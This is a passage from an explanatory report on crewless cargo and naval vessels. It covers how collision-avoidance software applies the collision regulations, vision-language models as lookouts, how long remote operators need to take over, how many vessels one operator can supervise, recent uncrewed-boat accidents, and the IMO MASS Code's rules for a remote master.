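| Turn 30° to port | 1.04 nautical miles | 19 minutes | Own ship |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.26 nautical miles | 17 minutes | The other ship |

The two 30-degree turns give the same distance and depart equally far from the planned course, so the rule term is the main reason the software turns to starboard, behind the other ship, rather than to port, across its bow. If the designer gives that term too little weight, some other small difference, such as a buoy to starboard, could make the software turn to port instead.

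Designers can also make rules into hard constraints, so that the software excludes any manoeuvre that breaks one. Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, note that this gives strict compliance but leaves fewer manoeuvres to choose from. They penalise rule-breaking instead. Their planner simulates many random sequences of thruster commands and takes a weighted average of them. The weight of sequence k is proportional to exp(−(S_k − S_min)/λ), where S_k is its total penalty, S_min is the lowest penalty in the sample, and λ determines how strongly the sequences with the lowest penalties dominate the average. The planner also samples movements for the other boats at the same time, so it can allow for them giving way.

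In 780 randomised simulations on maps of Amsterdam's canals, every boat reached its goal without a collision. Two small prototypes then completed twenty head-on and crossing encounters outdoors with no collisions or rule violations. These results are encouraging for canal boats with four thrusters each, but a loaded cargo ship needs much more room to correct a poor choice.

During the manoeuvre, the software also has to check that it is still working. The other ship may turn too, or own ship may respond more slowly than the model predicted because of wind or a heavy load. Frequent recalculation deals with this, but a planner that recalculates every five seconds can keep making small changes. The terms that penalise a change from the previous choice are meant to limit these.

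### Four rules that resist coding

Under Rule 8, avoiding action should be positive and taken in ample time, and a change of course or speed should be large enough for another ship to notice readily. The rule discourages a series of small changes and requires a safe passing distance, but it gives no numbers for any of this. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) supplies some. It treats an encounter as real once it has lasted a set time, then requires the course change within a second set time and an end to the collision risk within twice that second time.

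The values make a big difference. If own ship in the example waits seven minutes before turning 30 degrees, it passes at about half a mile instead of one. In *Navigation-GPT* (2025), a navigator based on a language model met a simulated ship head-on in an emergency case, turned to starboard as the rules require, and passed at 0.16 nautical miles, or about 300 metres. Whether that is a "safe distance" depends on the size of the ships, their speed and the room available.

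Rule 17 requires the ship with right of way to hold its course and speed at first. It *may* act as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action, and it *must* act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. That point depends on how quickly the other ship can turn, which the first ship's software generally has to guess.

A ship that acts too early can undo the other ship's manoeuvre. Suppose that in the example own ship correctly turns 30 degrees to starboard, but at the same moment the other ship stops waiting and turns 30 degrees to port. They are then on a collision course again and will meet in about 10 minutes instead of 14. Under Rule 17, a powered ship that acts early in a crossing must therefore not turn to port for a vessel on its port side, if circumstances allow. This restriction is easy to code, but recognising when the other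 ship's inaction has become "apparent" is difficult, since a ship that has just begun a slow turn looks much like one that is doing nothing.

**Rule 5** requires ships to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight and hearing as well as all other available means, so that they can make a full appraisal of the situation. Cameras and microphones can cover sight and hearing if the rule is about obtaining information, but not if it requires a person to do the perceiving. Hearing matters because ships use whistle signals to announce a turn or to express doubt about another ship's intentions, and fog signals when they can't see each other.

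The give-way rules apply only to ships in sight of one another, meaning that one can observe the other visually. In fog, with only a radar contact, a different rule applies and neither ship has right of way. The definition of "in sight" was written before anyone needed to ask whether a camera counts as visual observation. If it does, the quality of the camera can change which rules apply, and a thermal camera complicates this further.

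**Rule 2** is the hardest. Under it, following the other rules doesn't excuse a ship from neglecting any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen, which sailors call good seamanship. It also allows a ship to depart from the rules when special circumstances make that necessary to avoid immediate danger. A planner that treats the rules as hard constraints can't depart from them at all, while one that treats breaches as penalties can depart whenever doing so gives the lowest total penalty, which is looser than Rule 2 allows. For example, Trevisan and colleagues' canal planner can trade compliance against progress when no compliant manoeuvre exists, but a wish to make progress is not an immediate danger. Trevisan and colleagues also cite work that ties departures to the level of risk, which seems closer to Rule 2.

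### Can software comply?

One argument for letting software decide how to avoid a collision is that most encounters in open water involve two ships and are mainly geometry. Programmers can write the main duties as formal rules, test them on thousands of simulated encounters, and monitor compliance while the ship is sailing. Many captains already put a number on a vague phrase when they tell their officers to call them if another ship will pass within a stated distance.

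People are also rather poor at keeping a lookout. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) cites the British marine accident investigators, who reported in 2025 that collisions between merchant vessels showed no sign of falling and that humans are not good at monitoring. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) repeats an estimate that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions. Such figures are weaker evidence for software than they seem, because nobody counts the collisions that human judgement prevented, and software introduces its own errors.

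The argument for human judgement is that the regulations are deliberately worded openly. The drafters couldn't list every special circumstance, so they relied on a shared practice that officers learn over years at sea. An officer may guess from a yacht's wandering course that nobody is watching, or know that fishing boats off a certain port turn back towards their nets. A programmer can write a rule for any such case, but only after somebody has thought of it. Compliance also depends on the people in the other ship recognising what the crewless ship is doing and expecting it to continue.

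On balance, software can plausibly comply when it meets one ship in open water with good sensors. The doubts are greater in crowded water, in poor visibility, and wherever the right action depends on what something means rather than on where it is. (A court may also judge compliance after an accident, with hindsight, which is a separate problem.)

### Can a vision-language model supply some of the judgement?

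A blue and white flag on a buoy can mean that divers are below. A planner that uses only geometry treats the buoy as a small obstacle to pass at the usual distance. *Foundation models on the bridge* (December 2025) tested whether vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can account for such meanings.

The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten each showing diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The scenes with diver flags and people were real photographs. For the fires and signs, they used an AI image editor to add the hazard to photographs taken from their vessel. Other software marked the water in each picture and drew up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths that stayed within it by some margin. The model could choose one of the paths or stay in place. If it failed to answer properly, the vessel would stay in place.

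The models described the scenes fairly well. GPT-5 marked each answer from 0 to 1, giving half the marks for recognising the hazard and a quarter each for explaining why it mattered and proposing a sensible response. The best model scored 0.87 and took at least 30 seconds, while a faster one scored 0.83 in under six seconds. These scores call for some caution because versions of GPT-5 were among the highest scorers, although the marker wasn't shown which company's model had written each answer. The models had the most trouble with small, faint hazards. Of the answers about diver flags, 64% fell in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with about 1% of those about fires.

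Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the paths in each picture, and a path counted as acceptable if 60% of them approved it. The best model, taking a majority of three attempts, chose an acceptable path in 68% of scenes. A rule of always staying put was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and a rule of always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. There were only 40 scenes, so the 95% intervals for the model (52% to 80%) and the starboard rule (35% to 65%) are wide, and they overlap. Both rules are also a much weaker comparison than a full collision-avoidance system would be.

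In the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated a minute's travel at one knot. The model's choices took the vessel 3.5 metres further from the fire on average, while holding course took it 4.3 metres closer. They also ran the system five times on a small research ferry in a harbour, with a diver flag and an operator ashore. It worked each time, but somebody raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. A ship at 12 knots travels about 185 metres in that time.

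The study gives reasonable grounds to think that such models could detect things that radar and conventional planners miss. Newer models would probably score higher on the same pictures. But a system that picks an unacceptable path in about a third of scenes falls short of good seamanship, and for now it would be safer to use it as an extra lookout than to let it steer.

### Explaining a manoeuvre to an officer

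When software proposes a manoeuvre for a person to approve, that person needs to know why the software chose it. In an April 2026 study, Jose and colleagues tried contrastive explanations, which give the reasons for choosing one manoeuvre over another.

The software compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn the other way. For each comparison, it finds the cost term on which the proposal has the largest advantage and states it in a short sentence. In the example, where the 30-degree turns to port and starboard give equal passing distances, it would probably cite Rule 15 as the reason for turning to starboard.

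Four experienced deck officers each watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre in each. All four accepted it in both encounters with a single ship. In the third trial, where two ships approached head-on, three declined. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a rule. One officer declined in the fourth trial, which involved two crossing ships.

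The third trial is the most interesting because the officers understood the software's reason and still disagreed. They treated the encounter as something to negotiate, which the software could not do. This fits the argument for human judgement well, but it doesn't show that the officers were right, since the simulated ships never changed course and nobody could reply by radio. Negotiating is also risky at sea, because it is easy to reach an agreement with the wrong ship.

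The officers generally found the explanations useful, but their ratings suggested that the explanations also added to their workload. One hardly looked at the explanation in the first encounter because the drawn path was enough, while another thought explanations could speed up decisions involving several ships. The researchers suggest showing them on demand. With only four participants, who could pause and rewind the video, the study can't establish whether explanations lead to better decisions. The test conditions also made the software's task easier, with an agile eight-metre boat, perfect data on the other ships' positions and no shallow water. It is also unclear whether an officer ashore could take in an explanation and act in time.

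### Results from sea trials

Published trials from 2025 and 2026 provide more information about detection than about choosing manoeuvres. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, assessed a camera system from the company Orca AI on a crewed container ship during an 828-mile voyage from Italy to Malta by way of Montenegro. EIN Presswire's *Lloyd’s Register assesses AI navigation technology in live vessel trial* reports that the system detected close or faint objects that were not always visible on traditional systems, including small boats without AIS. The assessment used precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the system reports). These are the right measures for a lookout, but Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* gives no figure for either.

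In a longer trial of the same product, five ships sailed more than 130,000 nautical miles and had 48% fewer close encounters per 1,000 miles, while their average minimum passing distance rose by 10%, according to PortNews' *Singapore shipowner Eastern Pacific Shipping expands Orca AI navigation system*. The figures come from Orca AI, and differences in route, traffic or season might explain part of the change. The officers still chose the manoeuvres, so the figures, if they hold up, show that officers do better with a good electronic lookout.

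There is less evidence for systems that recommend or choose manoeuvres. The Maritime Executive's *Texas A&M Researchers Develop "Smart" Collision-Avoidance System* (2026) describes an advisory system that combines radar images with a model of how the ship handles. The researchers tried it aboard a 70-metre research vessel and have only preliminary data. Robosys, a British software company, tested its navigation system in 55 simulated standard traffic scenarios at the Dutch research institute MARIN. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* reports that MARIN obtained scores for safety and rule compliance, but the article does not give them.

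The shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the defence company Anduril demonstrated a 368-ton vessel to the US Navy off California in 2026. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes roughly three and a half hours of autonomous navigation, changes of mission and responses to simulated or real system failures, but does not report how many ships the vessel had to avoid. Without that number and the passing distances, a successful demonstration provides little evidence of whether the software would have given way in time.

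## Whether a remote officer can step in in time

When the software on a crewless ship fails to give way in time, somebody elsewhere has to notice and act. IMO's MASS Code makes human backup a condition of giving a function to software. The people responsible for managing the ship's operations should "always be able and prepared to take over" from its autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. They should also have ample time before they assume responsibility, as in the traffic-lane example.

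Neither provision gives a figure in seconds. Read literally, they require more than any human can do, since nobody on a night watch is always prepared and every change of control carries some risk. A more reasonable reading is Rødseth and Wennersberg's handover condition, that the time available must exceed the time the operator needs. Both times can be estimated, at least roughly, and a navy that relies on a supervisor as a safeguard has to compare them too.

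### How long a takeover takes

Researchers who study automated cars distinguish takeover time, the time between an alert and a human's effective control, from the time budget, which is how long the situation allows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews the work on both. It also covers takeover performance, which matters because a driver can take the wheel quickly and still steer badly.

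A remote operator has to notice the alert, find the right ship on the screens, work out what is around it, decide what to do, and get an order through the link. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who follows the incoming information and decides whether to step in, from a passive one, who stays on standby until the system asks for help. The software may detect a problem and propose a solution for the operator to accept or reject, or it may detect the problem but have nothing to propose. There may also be no alert because only the operator has noticed the problem.

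Zhang and colleagues also describe software that tries to recover by itself for a set period before it calls for help. That makes sense for a minor fault, but if the software spends 20 seconds trying, the operator has 20 seconds less to step in.

The most direct measurement of takeover time on vessels comes from Shyshova and colleagues (2024), who published first experimental results for highly automated inland vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* summarises these results as showing that takeovers are likely to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. This is probably close to a best case, because a real operator may also have to deal with several vessels, poor visibility or a fault that makes some of the data unreliable.

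At NTNU, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, looked at what makes the task harder. They recruited 32 volunteers, some of them experienced navigators and others gamers, and had them supervise simulated vessels. The experiment varied four other conditions:

- 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring beforehand
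- one vessel or three
- 20 or 60 seconds to deal with the critical event
- a decision support system, or none

Each volunteer completed one task in which the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and one in which the volunteer had to detect the event and take control.

People did worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers were better overall. This differs somewhat from a preprint of the study (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), which reported an advantage for gamers that depended on the number of vessels and on decision support. The study had only 32 volunteers for 32 combinations of conditions (five factors with two settings each), so findings about particular combinations are fragile. The separate effects of vessel numbers, time and decision support appear in both versions and deserve more confidence. The effect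 of time shows that 20 seconds is harder than 60, but it doesn't establish that 60 seconds is enough.

Experienced captains give much longer times. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), treat an ordinary crewed ship as autonomous from its captain's point of view, because it runs without the captain until the officer of the watch calls. The captain then has to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly. They surveyed 47 qualified masters, 38 of whom said that an officer had called them to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

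The masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. The longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes. More experienced masters didn't report being any faster. In the most stressful calls they could remember, the masters took 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes available.

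These are recollections from a small, self-selected group, and they include the walk to the bridge, which an operator sitting at a console doesn't have to make. So three minutes is too long as an estimate for an attentive remote operator. It may be about right for a master resting in another room, or for one of the few people kept on board a highly automated ship with no duty to watch it constantly. The averages also don't show the cases that matter most, where a slow response coincides with little time to act.

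The figures range from 20 seconds to 3 minutes partly because the inland experiments and the survey measured different things, and the NTNU study fixed the time available in advance. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) calls for robust tests and standardised assessments that compare remote operators' awareness of a situation with that of navigators on site. Until those exist, a company that claims its operators can take over in 30 seconds should have to say what the operators were doing beforehand and what counted as taking over.

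### Attention, trust and the missing feel of the ship

A familiar argument against relying on human supervisors is that people's minds wander when they watch a system that rarely needs them. Wróbel and colleagues treat this as widely accepted. In the NTNU experiment, volunteers who monitored for longer were more affected by boredom, but this made only a small difference to their performance. However, monitoring for 30 minutes in an experiment, with some reason to expect that something will happen, is very different from being in the third hour of a night watch when nothing has happened for a month.

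The Code's guidance on watchkeeping is to design duties that maintain attentiveness. This could mean giving the operator regular work, such as checking the ship's position against a second source, instead of hours of pure watching. But an operator who is busy checking one ship is not looking at the others.

An operator can also be wide awake and still trust the software too much. If it has handled the last 500 encounters correctly, checking the next one carefully seems like a waste of effort. That trust may be justified on average, but past successes in clear weather are poor evidence about a wooden boat at night, and the operator may not know which cases the software handles badly. Better software also gives the operator fewer chances to practise, so it can leave them less ready for the occasional failure. This is one reason to hold regular drills, which under the Code should extend to remote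 operators.

Officers on board can also feel the hull slam when the ship is going too fast for the waves, hear a change in the engine, and notice the ship leaning further than usual in a turn. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, argues that remote operators lose these physical cues and so depend more on the technology. Sensors can measure much of this, and a good accelerometer measures motion more precisely than an officer can feel it. But an officer notices a slam even while thinking about something else, whereas a remote operator has to look at the right display or rely on the designer having included an alarm for it.

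In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people acted as shore-based operators of simulated cargo vessels, using a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. The results suggested that problems could remain even when the equipment was supposedly reliable, and that the operators' own perceptual limits were among the main difficulties. Six people are too few to estimate how often such problems would occur, but the study is some evidence against assuming that a bridge moved ashore will work the same way.

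A crewless ship also lacks an officer to explain what is going on. In Wróbel and colleagues' survey, 37 masters rated the help they got in their most stressful call. Twenty-seven found the handover by the officer of the watch effective, while 18 found the bridge alarms effective and 11 found them ineffective. An officer can say that the fishing boat to port has been behaving strangely for ten minutes, which no standard alarm would report. An operator taking over from software has only the alarms and displays, at least at first. The short explanations that Jose and colleagues tested might provide some of the missing information if the operator has time to read them.

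### Eighty-five seconds

Two boats one nautical mile apart are each doing 30 knots on courses that cross at right angles. They are closing at 30 × √2, or about 42.4 knots, and will collide in 85 seconds.

The operator can't use all of that time. Suppose the software needs 10 seconds to confirm the danger and get an alert ashore, and the boat needs 15 seconds to turn clear after receiving an order. Both figures are assumptions, and fairly generous for a small, agile boat with a good link. They leave the operator 60 seconds. The next table applies three takeover times to this example: the lower limit from the inland experiments, the longer window in the NTNU study, and roughly what the masters reported for emergencies.

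| Takeover time | Result when the boats start one mile apart | Separation needed for a successful takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 40 seconds to spare | 0.5 nautical miles |
| 60 seconds | Nothing to spare | 1.0 nautical mile |
| 3 minutes | 2 minutes too late | 2.4 nautical miles |

The comfortable margin in the first row depends on detecting the other boat a full mile away. A low boat without AIS may not show up that early. If the sensors find it at half a mile, the boats will meet in 42 seconds, and even a 20-second takeover will come slightly too late. The operator would also have no time to correct a mistake, such as turning the wrong way because the camera was pointing aft.

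A remote officer can step in much more easily when the ships are slow. The two 12-knot ships in the earlier crossing example had 14 minutes. If the operator spends three of those taking over and then orders the same 30-degree turn, the ships still pass about 0.8 nautical miles apart instead of one. So even a remote officer who reacts rather slowly can be a real safeguard against collision for a cargo ship in open water. On a fast naval boat in traffic, the software has to avoid the collision by itself, and the human's useful decisions come earlier, such as whether the boat should enter the area and how fast it may go there.

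A stop button would shorten the takeover, since an operator can press it without fully understanding the scene. It may well be the best emergency control on a light boat. But stopping can put the boat in the way of vessels behind it, so the operator still needs some idea of the traffic.

The software could also alert the officer sooner. The Code's examples of alerts include one for a critical system that is about to leave its operational design domain, which can come before anything has gone wrong. At 2.4 miles, though, many encounters will resolve themselves because the other boat turns or was never on a collision course. Earlier alerts therefore mean more false ones. Operators may start to ignore them, and each one takes attention away from other ships. Under the Code, designers should also keep the number of alerts down, especially high-priority ones, so they can't simply give the officer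 more time by raising an alarm for every distant contact.

In a report on remote navigation of inland vessels, MARIN drew the cautious conclusion that, without a reliable fallback, a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse to regain control in time. Keeping an operator aboard removes most of the saving from remote operation, but the conclusion follows whenever the boat can't stay safe on its own for longer than someone ashore needs to respond.

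### One operator, several ships

Much of the economic case for remote operation depends on having fewer operators than ships. Man and Persson, writing about remote centres for ferries, note that one operator may have to supervise several vessels at once. Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of machines one person can handle the **fan-out**, and estimate it like this:

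fan-out = (time a vessel can be left alone ÷ attention time it needs) + 1

If each vessel can be left alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of vessels one operator can handle, is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. During the 10 minutes when the first vessel needs nothing, the operator can attend to five others for 2 minutes each. This assumes that no two vessels need attention at the same time, and it leaves the operator no free time.

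In practice, several vessels can need attention at the same time. In this example, each of the six vessels needs attention for 2 minutes out of every 12, or one-sixth of the time. If the demands arise independently, the chance that no vessel needs attention at a given moment is (5/6)⁶, or 33%, and the chance that exactly one does is 6 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵, or 40%. Two or more therefore need attention at once 26% of the time.

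Even this is optimistic, because it assumes somebody attends to every vessel immediately. With a single operator, the second vessel has to wait, and a third may join the queue. A standard queueing model with the same averages, but random intervals and lengths of attention, gives considerably worse results.

| Vessels per operator | Two or more need attention, with immediate help for each | Two or more need attention, with one operator and a queue |
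|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% of the time | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | 15% |
| 4 | 13% | 28% |
| 6 | 26% | 58% |

A two-minute wait hardly matters if the operator only needs to approve a small change of route, and the vessel can slow down or enter a fallback state in the meantime. The same wait is a serious problem for one of the 30-knot boats. The number of vessels one operator can safely supervise therefore depends on the most urgent request the software may make, which an average doesn't show.

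The attention time also has to include the time the operator needs to understand each vessel's situation again. If the 2 minutes cover only the decision and the operator needs 3 more to catch up, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3. More frequent alerts also reduce the fan-out. If each vessel needs help after 5 minutes instead of 10, and the attention time stays at 2 minutes, the fan-out is 3.5, which in practice means three vessels.

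The demands are also not independent, because fog, jamming or a network failure can affect every boat in an area at once. The formula is therefore least reliable when a fleet most needs its operators. When the Starlink outage left two dozen naval boats adrift off California, they all needed attention at the same time.

The Code deals with these problems through rules on staffing plans and alerts, which set no maximum number of ships per operator. A centre that operates several ships should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship, listing the people required. It also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, approved by every flag state that issued one of the documents. Six documents could each list one qualified operator, with the same person filling all six positions. The plan should reveal this double counting if the flag states look for it. Under the Code,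 staffing should also account for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, which in effect rules out a plan based on average workload.

A workstation covering several ships should sort alerts by ship and be able to pass the handling of selected ships to another workstation. Abnormal situations that affect more than one ship should count as alarms. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control the ship until the emergency is over. If one person supervises six ships and one catches fire, somebody else has to take over the other five, and has to understand their situations first. The shore centre that Krogness describes relies on this kind of transfer to a second crew. The transfer is itself another takeover, so the company needs enough spare operators and has to involve them early.

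Naval ambitions go further. Reuters reports that the United States wants boats that can move in swarms without human command. In April 2025 the US Navy's purchasing unit for such boats announced a successful demonstration of the software that controls them and called it a major step forward. Such demonstrations can show that software can direct several boats, but the Navy would also have to publish how many people were watching, how often they stepped in, and how many boats needed help at the same time to show that one person can supervise them safely.

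The Navy used far more people per boat on at least one long voyage. NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, sent a crewless solar-powered boat called Lightfish from South Carolina to Portugal between late June and 9 September 2025, and a team ashore monitored it around the clock. The team was also testing the boat's communications, so Lightfish may not have needed that much supervision.

In December 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge* reported that most remote centres still had one operator responsible for one vessel. It also reported no known published demonstration of one operator supervising several vessels robustly, with acceptable performance, in realistic conditions. One-to-many supervision may work sooner for slow vessels on quiet routes, where the neglect time is long and a request can wait. The NTNU result for three vessels is a reason to build up from one or two and measure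 performance at each step, instead of basing staffing on a calculated fan-out of six.

### Accidents at Baltimore and off California

In August 2024 an uncrewed boat operated by Maritime Applied Physics (since renamed BlackSea Technologies) was involved in a collision at Baltimore. The US Coast Guard reported in January 2026 that the boat's collision avoidance was off and the observers were inattentive.

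Testers can have good reasons to switch off collision avoidance, such as trying out another function or running boats close together. But the observers must then detect every danger themselves, without software alerts, as in the harder of the two tasks in the NTNU study. The boat nominally had a human safeguard, but such an arrangement may not reveal that the human has stopped watching. A sensible precaution would be to limit the boat's speed whenever collision avoidance is off, unless somebody confirms at short intervals that they are steering.

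The US Navy had two accidents in tests off California the following summer. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor. According to the Navy's statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the uncrewed boat received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. The Navy stopped the test and added safety procedures.

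The Navy didn't answer DefenseScoop's question about whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says a human sent it, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

The other accident happened in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck, landed back in the water and seemed to continue on its course. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive judged from the footage that the stalled boat was a Saronic Corsair and the moving one a BlackSea GARC, a small, fast naval boat.

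An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. Neither the pause nor the statement shows what caused the accidents.

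The July collision may have been a fan-out problem, with people concentrating on the stalled boat when the moving one needed attention more urgently. But it isn't clear who was supervising the moving boat or whether anyone tried to stop it. If the link between the control software and the boat had failed, even a quick, attentive operator might have sent the right order to no effect. A useful rule for such tests would be to stop or divert every nearby boat as soon as one stalls, before anyone tries to diagnose the fault.

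In the June accident, the captain of the support boat was close enough to see the crewless boat start moving. But he was only towing it, and he probably had no way to shut down its engine in the seconds before it reached him. Anyone working that close to a crewless boat should have their own stop control, so they don't depend on a remote operator noticing in time.

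## The merchant master ashore

On a merchant ship, the remote operators work under a master. The MASS Code keeps that post even when nobody is on board, but lets the master work ashore. Whether the master then actually commands the ship depends on what the master can see, how quickly command can pass to someone else, and how many ships the master has to oversee.

### Adoption, scope and timetable

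The Maritime Safety Committee of the IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the adoption followed nearly a decade of discussion, legal work and trials. The rules about people came late. Marine Link, relaying news from DNV, reported that the committee had finished 18 chapters at its previous session and that the main one left was on the human element. A working group took up that chapter in the autumn of 2025.

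The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. These are generally ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, on international voyages. IMO also invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service. It can cover a ship with a full crew if software or people ashore carry out even one function that the crew would otherwise perform.

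Governments have been able to use the Code since 1 July 2026, but none has to. A flag state may therefore approve a crewless ship that another country doesn't want in its ports, so in practice a crewless ship on an international voyage needs at least two governments to accept it. The resolution urges governments to help such ships operate once satisfied that they comply with the Code and any extra safety measures needed in their own waters. At the May session, one state repeated that it had the right to regulate their entry.

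| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 14–18 December 2026 | The committee's next session works on a framework for an experience-building phase, in which governments report how the voluntary Code performs |
| 2028 | Work on a mandatory Code begins |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adoption of the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code enters into force |

The December dates come from the invitation letter, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The later dates are less firm. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, accepting that it might have to revisit the date. The group also ran out of time in May to discuss the experience-building phase, so governments do not yet have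 a common form for reporting what they learn. The delegations that thought 2032 unrealistic are probably right, because if governments start reporting in 2027 and drafting begins in 2028, the drafters will have about a year's evidence, from what may be very few ships.

### What makes someone the master

Every ship under the Code should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, whatever the mode of operation. IMO allows the master to be on board or at a remote operations centre, but the master should have the means to intervene when necessary. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time.

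Under the Code, the master should be on board whenever crew or anyone else is. The Norwegian cargo ship Marit, with two people aboard, would need a master aboard too if the Code applied to it. As IMO words it, the rule also covers visitors. Many ports require a ship to take a pilot, a local expert who boards to guide it through difficult water, so a crewless ship that stops outside the harbour for a pilot would apparently have to collect a master first. Owners will have good reason to seek ports where the pilot can work from shore.

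The master also controls the voyage plan. The software needs the master's approval for the original plan, even if it drafted the plan itself, and for later changes. A requirement built into the navigation system is stronger than a written instruction to ask the master, because the software can't proceed without approval. But the master may still approve a plan without reading it carefully, especially if the software has always been right before.

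A remote master should keep the same power to refuse the company's orders on safety grounds, which the Code calls overriding authority, but it is probably harder to use ashore. A captain in mid-ocean is a long way from head office, while a remote master may work down the corridor from the manager who wants the cargo delivered on time. IMO also allows a company other than the shipowner to run the remote centre, under its own safety management system. A master employed by that company who wants to delay a voyage may have to disappoint both the employer and the employer's customer.

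The officers under the master raise another legal difficulty. STCW, the 1978 international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires the officer on navigational watch to be on the bridge or in a place directly associated with it, such as the chartroom. Under the Code, a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as such a place, even if it is on another continent. According to IMO, one delegation said there was too little experience with remote centres to decide this and that the decision should wait for the experience-building phase. The working group kept the provision anyway. The Code is voluntary and can't amend a binding treaty, so another government could still dispute this reading.

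The committee also decided that the Code did not yet need separate provisions on how far a master may delegate tasks. A master at sea can usually reach the bridge in a few minutes and see what the officer has done with the ship, which a master ashore cannot do. The omission may still do no harm, since masters at sea delegate constantly.

### A nine-day voyage with two handovers

A hypothetical Norwegian-flagged cargo ship crosses from Bergen to Halifax in nine days with nobody aboard. Norway has approved centres in Bergen, Halifax and St John's to operate it. Captains Aas, Brown and Clarke work at these centres, and all have trained on the ship.

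| Time | Event | Master | Centre in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:00 | Aas approves the voyage plan and the ship sails | Aas | Bergen |
| Day 5, 12:00 | Brown starts studying the traffic, the weather and the ship's known faults | Aas | Bergen |
| Day 5, 12:40 | Brown accepts command, and control moves to Halifax | Brown | Halifax |
| Day 7, 02:00 | A power failure cuts off the Halifax centre, and the ship enters a fallback state | Brown | None |
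| Day 7, 02:06 | St John's takes control, and Clarke starts studying the situation | Brown | St John's |
| Day 7, 02:30 | Clarke accepts command | Clarke | St John's |
| Day 9, 15:00 | The ship berths in Halifax | Clarke | St John's |

In the orderly handover on day 5, Aas stays in command for the 40 minutes that Brown spends reading, so if the ship has to avoid a fishing boat at 12:35, Aas decides what to do. The IMO wants a new master to have sufficient time, resources and procedures to understand the situation before taking responsibility, but does not specify how many minutes.

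In the example, legal command and technical control move at the same moment. IMO deals with them in separate chapters and doesn't expressly require them to move together. If command had moved first, Brown would have been master of a ship that only people in Bergen could steer. Brown could still have given them orders, but it would be much clearer if both centres recorded a single time for the two transfers.

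On day 7 command and control are separated anyway. From 02:00 to 02:06 Brown is still the master, because nobody has taken over, but can't see the ship or send it an order, and can only telephone St John's. For the next 24 minutes, operators in St John's can steer the ship while Brown commands them by telephone from a building without power. Clarke could reunite command and control by accepting command at 02:06, but would then be responsible for a ship whose situation Clarke had not yet understood.

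The new master should also be "fully familiar" with the ship and the centre beforehand. Nobody can get to know a ship in 24 minutes. The captains in the survey described earlier thought they needed only a few minutes, but they were aboard ships they already knew. A backup centre is therefore useful only if the company has trained masters there in advance and the flag state has put the centre on the ship's list. The company has to pay for this even if the backup never takes over.

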